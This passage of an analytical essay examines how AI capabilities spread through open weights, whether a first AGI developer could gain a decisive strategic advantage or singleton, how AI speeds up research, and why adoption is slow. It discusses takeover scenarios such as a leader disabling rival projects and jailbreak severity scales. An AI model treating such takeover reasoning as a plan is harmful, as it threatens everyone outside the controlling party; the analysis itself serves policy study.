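Uren's argument applies to more than hacking. If one capable developer publishes its weights, everyone has the capability permanently, however careful the other developers were. This becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten developers can build a system and each, deciding independently, has an 80 percent chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all ten do so is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. Restraint would then cost the careful developers money and deprive their customers of useful tools, and it would probably still not prevent the capability from spreading.

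The result depends heavily on how many developers have the capability, and that number starts at one. With three developers, the chance that none publishes is 51 percent. Their decisions aren't fully independent, because a government can bind every developer in its territory, and a deadly attack could change many minds at once. Developers can also choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights, although much of the skill remained.

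The argument also leaves out time. Let $c_j$ be the date when developer $j$ reaches a capability and $w_j$ the time it then waits before publishing its weights. Leaving theft aside, the public gets the weights at

$$T = \min_j\,(c_j + w_j)$$

Suppose developer A reaches the capability in month 0 and B in month 3, and neither ever publishes its model weights. C reaches it in month 6 and publishes its weights a month later. D reaches it in month 12 and publishes at once. Weights with the capability first become public in month 7, so A and B have together delayed their release by seven months. Persuading C to hold back too would move the date to month 12. Persuading only D wouldn't change the date, because C would already have published. One permissive developer therefore limits how long the others can delay a capability, but it can't remove the delay unless it is also the first to reach it.

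The delay for Mythos-level hacking was about seven months, counting from 7 April and assuming that K3.1 Pro is truly equivalent. A leader that withholds a skill can also delay followers by preventing them from distilling it. This may have happened with K3 and browser attacks, though Moonshot may just have given that skill a low priority. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models in 2027 to match the best closed models of late 2026, so defenders may have a similar interval before open models match the leaders' newest ones.

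The harm from restricting access depends on what attackers can already get. Restrictions that outlast the leading developer's advantage can hurt defenders more than attackers. In April, Anthropic's partners had a tool that criminals lacked. By November, a criminal could use K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in AISI's tests, while a small company without vetted access might find that Fable 5 passed its security questions to an older model.

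Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores low if it gives an attacker no abilities beyond those of widely available tools, including weaker models. If developers judged their own access rules the same way, they would relax each restriction as free models caught up. Anthropic would then have little reason to restrict the skills that Mythos 5 showed on the two networks where K3.1 Pro did at least as well, but it could still restrict the ability to write new browser attacks until an open model had shown that too.

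## Could the first developer keep AGI to itself?

A permissive developer can end another's monopoly only by catching up with it. Some people expect that nobody will catch up with the first AGI, because its owner will use it for research and pull further ahead every month. For one developer to keep AGI to itself for many years, five things would have to be true:

1. One developer reaches AGI with a clear lead.
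2. AGI speeds up that developer's research more than its rivals' research.
3. The model's weights and the methods behind it stay secret.
4. Rivals can't obtain enough computing power, or enough help from a state, to build their own.
5. The developer, or the government it answers to, chooses not to share.

If each of the five premises had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five holding would be $0.7^5$, or about 17 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, but it illustrates how an argument that needs five premises can be unlikely to hold even when each premise is likely. But a single event could make several premises true together. For example, a government that took over the project could hide its methods, keep chips from its rivals and forbid sharing.

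### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let it dominate the world. The project might never use this advantage, but if it did, it could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be anything from a democracy to a tyranny.

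A company could own the only AGI and still lack a decisive advantage, for example if it were no match for a nuclear-armed state. Conversely, Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone dominance, if different people controlled different copies.

In the same guide, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. If they hoard it, the rest of the world still does more research than they do and overtakes them. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The required increase is smaller now that developers have grown. Anthropic is currently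 spending on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and by the same calculation a developer of that size would need to become 250 times more productive.

One reader replied that a project wouldn't have to match the world economy if it could defeat the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing other people's. He took more seriously a scenario in which the value of different resources changes abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became the main source of wealth and power, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent.

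### How clear a lead could be

Mythos Preview is the best recent evidence that one developer could reach AGI early, since it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill. But OpenAI released a model with some of the same skill 16 days later, and the biggest laboratories are usually within weeks or a few months of one another in general ability. To gain a clear lead in AGI, a developer would need a breakthrough that rivals were not close to making, or a long period of secret internal use.

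Bostrom looked for typical leads in six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Leader | Time until the other country had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
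| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

The median is 20 months. These were contests between two superpowers willing to spend almost any amount, so they are most like a race between two leading laboratories, or two governments, with similar budgets. Other countries took far longer. France launched its first satellite eight years after the Soviet Union did, and China first put a person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union.

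These figures are an imperfect guide to AGI, for which the lags could be shorter or longer. A country that wanted a bomb had to build plants to make the uranium or plutonium, whereas a rival AI company may already have suitable data centres running, which suggests shorter lags. But AGI, unlike a bomb, might help its owner design better versions of the technology, which could lengthen them.

Secrets that need no factory are a closer comparison. By the early 1970s, Britain's communications-security agency had discovered the two main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages. It kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978, long before the agency disclosed its work. China, by contrast, kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years and punished anyone who revealed the technique with death. By Bostrom's account,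 that monopoly ended around AD 300, when a Japanese expedition captured silkworm eggs and four girls and forced them to explain the craft. Bostrom observes that the first holder's lead over others has tended to shrink as knowledge has spread faster.

People still disagree about whether the American nuclear monopoly gave a decisive advantage. Early bombs had yields of around 20 kilotons, and bombers had to get through Soviet air defences to drop them. A commenter on Grace's guide added that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, one contributor argued instead that the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but chose not to press its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war at the time. If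 that contributor is right, the monopoly ended because the United States was unwilling to use force, and an AGI monopoly could end the same way.

### What faster research does to a lead

Suppose a leader builds AGI six months before its nearest follower, and AGI makes the leader's research five times as fast. By the time the follower reaches AGI at the ordinary pace, the leader is $6 \times 5 = 30$ months of ordinary progress ahead. If the follower's research then also becomes five times as fast, it needs another six months to reach the leader's current position, and by then the leader has made another 30 months of ordinary progress.

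The lag is therefore still six months, but the gap in capability is five times what it was. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles with every 5.5 months of ordinary progress, as Mozilla's fit suggests. A leader with six months of progress over the follower can then handle tasks about twice as long, while a leader with 30 months of progress over the follower can handle tasks about 44 times as long.

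The follower still gets AGI in month 6, so a speed-up alone only lets the leader keep each new system exclusive for six months. The monopoly on AGI itself lasts longer only if something slows or stops the follower.

The example also assumes that each month of progress takes as much effort as the last. Research often gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Let $E$ be the effort a developer has made since reaching AGI, in months of work at the ordinary pace, and suppose that each further month of progress takes about 5 percent more effort than the one before. Total progress is then

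$$P = \frac{\ln(1 + 0.05E)}{0.05}$$

In its first six months with AGI, the leader puts in 30 months' worth of effort but makes only about 18 months of progress. After that the gap shrinks, because the follower is still making easier discoveries than the leader.

| Months since the first AGI | Gap with constant returns | Leader's progress with diminishing returns | Follower's progress with diminishing returns | Gap with diminishing returns |
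|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 18.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 27.7 | 18.3 | 9.4 |
| 24 | 30 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 4.8 |

All the gaps and progress figures are in months of ordinary progress. The follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months later, so the lag in time is six months in every row.

Progress could instead accelerate, which is the case that worried Bostrom. He imagined a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It then takes only three more months to reach strong superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in nearly every field. A follower six months behind would still be three months short of its own crossover when the leader finished. Bostrom thought the leader might then disable the competing projects and make its lead permanent.

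In all of these versions, the follower gets no speed-up until it has AGI. That is probably too pessimistic, because a system slightly short of AGI would also be useful for research. If such a system doubled the follower's speed, the follower would do its remaining six months of work in three, and the leader would by then be 15 months of progress ahead instead of 30.

### How much AI speeds up research now

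Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

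That figure measures who does the work, as judged by the company's own model, and is only weak evidence of speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual rate, research would go $1/(1-0.26)$, or about 1.35, times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, AI would have to do 80 percent of the work. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

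OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding for the systems that run finished models. The success rate could also change because researchers choose harder or easier tasks to hand over. The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they can't show which company is ahead.

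OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures of this kind, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, September 2026). People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The best outside estimate of the speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index of test scores. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration,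 so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

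A six-month lead is worth 12 months of ordinary progress if research runs at twice its usual speed, and 30 months if it runs at five times that speed. Going from twofold to fivefold could be hard while computing power is limited. In Tadepalli's model of research, a developer whose research compute stays the same needs about 19 times as much labour to go five times as fast. AGI might supply that labour cheaply, but running so many agents would use a lot of chips. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a much larger effect, with automated research compressing many years of progress into months.

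For the exclusivity argument to hold, the leader must also speed up more than its rivals. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic may therefore have pulled ahead of its rivals, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. OpenAI's agents improved in the same months, so at least one rival is getting some of the same benefit.

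### Keeping the methods secret

Anthropic already treats the details of its research speed as confidential. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks that it could not publish. An AGI could make secrecy easier. Bostrom argued that a project run largely by AI would have fewer human employees for competitors to hire or bribe. He also thought that a follower could fall too far behind to use the leader's new methods even if it learned about them, because they might depend on tools the follower didn't have.

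That protects the leader's later discoveries better than it protects the first AGI. Several companies will probably be close to AGI when one of them gets there, and their staff will understand a hint about how it was done. Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop others from finding the answer themselves, as happened with the British cryptographers. Theft could end the secret sooner.

### Keeping rivals short of chips and money

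China's chip shortage best supports the premise about computing power, since it could hold Chinese developers back for years. But the premise doesn't hold for the first developer's most likely rivals, other American companies that own huge numbers of chips and can raise money to buy more. The first developer can't stop these companies from using or buying chips, but a government could, by taking control of every American project or reserving chips for the leader.

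Rival governments would also have more reason to help their own developers once they saw the lead. Bostrom expected powerful states to nationalise projects on their territory that looked close to a breakthrough, and to try to acquire foreign ones by any means, from bribery to military conquest. He allowed that intelligence agencies might notice too late. That was more likely in 2014, when they seemed to pay little attention to AI, than it is now. In the past year, the US government ordered one company to withdraw its models and asked another to delay a release.

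### Choosing not to share

A developer with AGI would have a practical reason to keep it to itself, because the chips not used to serve customers would be worth more once research went five times as fast. Fear of misuse could be another reason, as it was with Mythos. Governments might forbid sharing for military reasons. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give its holder a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.

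The main reason to doubt that a developer would keep hoarding AGI is that it would forgo income while its rivals sold their best models. Grace expects either selling or hoarding to be obviously better in the circumstances. She compares the developer to a lone inventor of writing. Writing might have looked like a good way to seek power alone, but its inventor would probably have gained little by keeping it secret.

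The developer could also keep AGI internal and sell what it produces, such as drugs, software and weaker models. This compromise would satisfy many investors and make it easier to keep AGI private for a few years. But each new company or government leader could reverse the decision.

### The dispute over open models in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and races a Chinese rival. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down. Nearly everything important in the scenario happens inside a few secretive organisations. The online essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* criticised this in detail.

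The essay criticizes *AI 2027* for mentioning open source only once, in passing, and never discussing open models. The critic assumes that open models trail the best closed ones by about a year. In the scenario, tests in February 2028 show that a new model can offer plans for making "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which could destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could have a model with that ability by February 2029. The critic questions why the scenario treats the ability as terrifying in 2028 but doesn't mention it a year later, when it could be widely available. A slowdown might make things worse, because people would be exposed to dangerous open models for longer before stronger AI could help protect them.

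Kokotajlo replied in the comments that, up to 2027, open models would not be good enough to create a pandemic virus on their own, and few groups would want their help to do it. He said he would be much more worried if someone showed him ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. He thought a minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, although this was far from guaranteed. By then an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the armed forces. It would probably discover any terrorists who used the open model, and if it didn't, it would know how to limit the damage. He wasn't confident in this and encouraged the critic to write a rival scenario.

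The critic also asked for evidence that a model one year behind would be irrelevant. Kokotajlo answered that it depends on the speed of takeoff, and that irrelevance follows from the speed *AI 2027* describes. The worked example supports him on the size of the gap, since with research at five times the ordinary speed, a follower one year behind is missing five years of ordinary progress. But a better AI makes a pathogen less dangerous only if people use that AI to build defences and are willing to let it watch for attackers. Whether the older model is irrelevant therefore depends on how the leader uses its AGI as well as on how far ahead it is. Kokotajlo added that in the race ending, OpenBrain would realistically carry out first strikes on any rivals that seemed a real threat, though he expected few or none to qualify.

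The critic has since proved closer to right about the size of the lag. Open models now trail by less than a year on most measures. If progress doubled in speed, a lag of 4 to 10 months would equal 8 to 20 months of progress at the ordinary pace, which would still leave open models well within the range where they matter. The essay was less accurate about who would publish them. It relied on Meta's ideological commitment to openness, but that commitment weakened and Chinese companies became the leading publishers.

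Another commenter suggested that one good paper might show how to turn an existing open model into a weak AGI for a few thousand dollars. That would undermine the premise about computing power, because nobody could then stop the spread by controlling large data centres. The commenter's example was a small open model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training in reasoning. This is much narrower than AGI, since the same model was terrible at everything else.

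### How rivals might respond

A rival state could sabotage the leader by hacking its data centres, corrupting its training runs or cutting its power. In the worked example, an attack that stopped the leader's research for two months would reduce the lag from six months to four, and the leader would lose ten months of ordinary progress. But sabotage risks retaliation, and the leader would have better AI to retaliate with.

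States might prefer to deter the leader by threatening such attacks if it tried to dominate them. A threat works only if both sides know what would trigger it, and a speed-up inside a company's research department is much harder to see than a missile test. Nuclear weapons are an older deterrent. In Luisa Rodriguez's account of an interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, her guests doubt that even AI could make a country certain of destroying all its enemy's weapons, since nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of a country's 600 warheads would leave 30. Her guests thought a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons was perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Trying to dominate a nuclear power therefore looks very dangerous for any country whose AI is merely as good as skilled people, and it might remain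 so for a country with superintelligence.

Companies could respond by merging. Suppose three followers of equal size, each six months from AGI, combined their staff and chips and worked three times as fast as each could alone. They would reach AGI in two months, when the leader would be 10 months of ordinary progress ahead, instead of 30 without the merger. A real merger would be slower because the companies would have to reconcile their software and agree on who was in charge. Competition law might also forbid the merger unless a government had ordered it.

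The remaining option is an agreement to slow down or share. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from having the option to verifiably slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Outsiders would need to see how fast each developer's research is going and how it uses its chips. Even a willing company is far from allowing that. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The parties would also want different terms. A leader six months ahead would lose its lead by pausing alone for six months, so it would probably insist that its rivals stop too.

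## Why access does not mean use

Even if the first developer sold its AGI, or a rival published the weights of an equivalent, most organisations would gain little until they had changed how they work, and some people couldn't use it at all. Electricity is the best-studied example of how long such changes can take.

The light bulb dates from 1879. By 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, which describes the economist Paul David's work. In a typical factory, a steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Some owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that this brought almost no measurable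 gain in productivity. Productivity rose when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, build lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order in which materials moved. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* dates the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, about four decades after the light bulb.

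A company that buys access to AGI may also have to reorganise. Its records might be on paper or in software that the AGI can't open. Its staff have to learn which jobs to hand over, and managers have to decide how much of the AGI's work to check. Other obstacles are outside the company's control. Courts and insurers decide who pays for a mistake, and regulators decide which uses are legal. Much valuable work also needs laboratories, machines or building materials that take time to make.

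### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The standard description is the logistic curve:

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the share of people using the technology at time $t$, $K$ is the share who will ever use it, $t_0$ is the date when half of those people have started, and $r$ sets the steepness of the curve. Growth is slow at first because newcomers have few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few potential users remain. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the final level takes $\ln(81)/r$, or about $4.4/r$. If $r$ is 0.4 per year, that is about 11 years, and doubling $r$ halves the time.

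A technology spreads faster when adopters gain more from it, when switching costs less and when others can easily see the results. It spreads more slowly when the old equipment still works. The owner of a sound steam engine, for example, had little reason to scrap it.

This curve counts users, and says nothing about how much each of them uses the technology. A house with one light bulb and a house full of electric appliances both count as one. Total use is

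$$U = N \times a \times d$$

where $N$ is the population, $a$ is the share who use the technology and $d$ is the average use per user, or depth. If the number of users doubles but the newcomers use it a quarter as much as the existing users, total use rises by only 25 percent. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once depth is included.

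### How long earlier technologies took to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. It also found that developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

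The averages hide a large change over time. *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) puts the average lag at 130 years for cotton-spinning spindles, dated to 1779, and at 110 years for a type of ship from 1788. Since then, the delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has steadily shrunk, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has grown. This growing gap accounts for the divergence in incomes during the twentieth century.

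A hosted AI model is available almost immediately wherever the provider offers its service and people have internet access. If AGI continues the historical pattern, it will reach most countries quickly, and the lasting differences will be in how much they use it. Those differences can take a long time to disappear. Comin and colleagues found that countries' levels of use converged at an average of 4 percent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. But convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

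### The argument that AI will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), use this history to argue that AI's transformative effects will arrive "on the timescale of decades". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect the effects to be large. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to use the product are separate stages, each with its own pace.
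2. Test scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to how useful a product will be.
3. A system that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to work unsupervised.
4. People, organisations and regulators change slowly, above all where a mistake could kill someone.
5. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades for these reasons, and AI faces the same obstacles.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the first premise. In its example, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Few critics would dispute these distinctions, but the first two stages now follow each other closely because developers sell the model itself as a product. OpenAI's customers got GPT-6 Astra about a month after its first known internal results.

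The second premise describes today's models well, as GLM-5.2's much weaker results on a private programming test suggest. It matters less for AGI, because a system that passed tests but couldn't do the work wouldn't be an AGI. The third premise also loses some force, but not all of it, because a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. Even if an AGI were reliable enough, customers would want to see a record of its performance first, and it takes years to find out how often a system makes rare, serious mistakes.

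The fourth premise is the strongest and the fifth is the weakest. Electricity companies had to build power stations and run wires to every customer, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. About three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people were using generative AI, while electric lighting had reached 3 percent of homes after two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that these people use AI only in shallow ways, and that the transformation depends on deeper use.

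Although they predict slow adoption, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference advise governments to "promote diffusion" and improve society's resilience. Nor do they think that technology alone determines what happens. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. If social effects are that hard to foresee, a forecast that adoption will take decades should also be treated as very uncertain.

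Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced physical labour, people could turn to mental work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines did that too. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that organisations often adopt things slowly but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change. Both objections are about the size of the change, which could be very large and still take decades. Anyone who argues that AI will spread quickly therefore has to explain why the old bottlenecks would no longer slow adoption.

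### Could AGI do the integrating itself?

Unlike an electric motor, an AGI could plan how to reorganize a workplace around itself. It could also find the right files, connect old software, write instructions and train staff, since these are all cognitive work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* therefore describes future AI as a "drop-in remote worker". Companies already know how to create an account for a remote worker, explain the job and review the results. If an AGI can work in the same way, using the same email, documents and video calls, the company doesn't need a new workflow.

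This would remove much of the delay in ordinary office work. Copying would help too, because once one copy has learned how a common accounting system works, the developer can give that copy's notes to all the others. Companies that refuse to change may also lose business to new companies that use AGI from the start, in which case adoption wouldn't have to wait for managers at the older ones to be convinced.

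But remote workers face obstacles too. They need permission to see confidential data, and they have to learn things nobody wrote down, such as which customer always pays late. An employer can also dismiss or sue a person who steals from it, while responsibility for an AI system's actions is less settled. The AGI can draft a contract that divides the liability, but the other side has to agree to it. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. Many of those institutions exist to settle conflicts between people, and greater intelligence on one side doesn't make the other side give in.

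### A software firm, a hospital and a building company

Software should be the easiest case, because the product is digital and programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might be using AI privately. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40 percent with the first generation, 140 percent with the first two together and 180 percent with all three. These gains shrank at each step towards a finished product.

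| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version with equal weights shows the effect:

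$$Y = \left(\frac{A^{-3} + H^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

$A$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent of $-3$ follows from the elasticity. If $A$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays the same, finished output $Y$ rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26 percent. But if $A$ rose to 2.8 and AI also doubled the capacity for review, $Y$ would be about 2.3 times its original level.

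Both sides can therefore find support in this study. Automating one stage achieved little, as people who expect slow diffusion would predict, but an AGI could do the later stages too. A software firm willing to let it review and release code might work several times faster within months.

Customers could then become the bottleneck. In a study of four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them; the study did not establish which. It also excluded software that companies build for internal use, where the gains could be larger.

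A hospital could put AGI to work on letters, appointments and billing fairly quickly. Diagnosis is harder because a doctor may have to check every answer. Suppose assessing a case takes ten minutes and checking the AGI's assessment takes four. The doctor can then handle two and a half times as many cases, and further improvements in the AGI won't raise that number until the hospital, its insurer and the regulator accept unchecked answers. Faster diagnosis also makes the queue for surgery longer if 100 patients a week need an operation and the surgeons can treat only 80. The AGI could still help by putting urgent patients first, avoiding unnecessary operations and scheduling the operating theatres better.

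A building company has the least to gain at first. Suppose a project takes 24 months: five for design, three for permits and 16 on site. If an AGI cuts the design work to one month, the project still takes 20 months. Better planning might save a few more months by preventing mistakes and late deliveries. A larger gain would need new building methods or robots, and factories would first have to make the equipment. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that construction made up a smaller share of Claude use than of American employment.

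The remote-worker argument seems right about the software firm and the hospital's office, but not about the hospital's wards. For the building company, an estimate of "decades" is more plausible, at least until AGI has improved the machines as well as the plans.

### Who was using AI in 2026

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. The worldwide share rose from 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8 percent in the second, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3 percent, followed by Singapore with 64.3 percent, while Thailand had 13.4 percent. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0 percent, even though most of the leading developers are based there (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

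Microsoft extrapolates from activity on its own products, adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the resulting figures are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The figures also count someone who asked one question in three months the same as someone who runs agents all day.

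These early figures can't show where adoption will level off. AI use worldwide was 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025. The logistic curve, fitted to the rise since then, forecasts 27 percent in 2028 if everyone will eventually use AI and 26 percent if only half the world will. By 2036 the forecasts are further apart, at 71 and 46 percent.

Anthropic measures depth of use better because it can see what people do with Claude, though only with Claude. By early 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). This does not show deep adoption, because a task counts even if only a small fraction of the people who do it use Claude. Coding and mathematical work made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer site.

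Experience also seems to matter. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 4 points more after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and type of use. Practice may explain only part of the difference, because Claude judged success and people who had found it useless had probably left. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a similar pattern in a *Science* study of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. The less experienced programmers used AI most, but the more experienced ones got the productivity gains.

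Employers have often been slower than their staff to take up AI. In a Microsoft survey, 58 percent of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, but only 26 percent thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). Microsoft sells AI tools and surveyed only people who already used AI, so the survey can't show how many firms have adopted it. It does suggest that many workers started using AI without a plan from their leaders.

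### How gaps persist when everyone has access

Use of AI rises with national income. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher output per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per person. Income can't be the whole explanation, since the United States is among the richest countries but has less than half the UAE's share of AI users.

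Gaps in use within a rich country can close quickly. Anthropic (2026) modelled American states as moving towards equal use per person, with each state's distance from the average (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied by $\beta$ every three months. For important twentieth-century technologies, $\beta$ was about 0.99, which halves the distance in 17 years. The estimate for Claude was 0.77, which halves it in eight months. That estimate came from a single three-month change, and by March Anthropic had raised its estimate of the time to roughly equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9 years.

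Use is not converging in this way across countries. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted Claude use in February 2026, up from 45 percent three months earlier. Microsoft's figures show the gap in AI use between the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South growing from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in mid-2026. The ratio of use between the two regions hardly changed, however, going from about 1.75 to 1.78. Both regions are still on the early part of the adoption curve, where the region with lower use falls further behind in percentage points even if it grows at the same percentage rate.

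Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares what people in the two regions need before they can use AI.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
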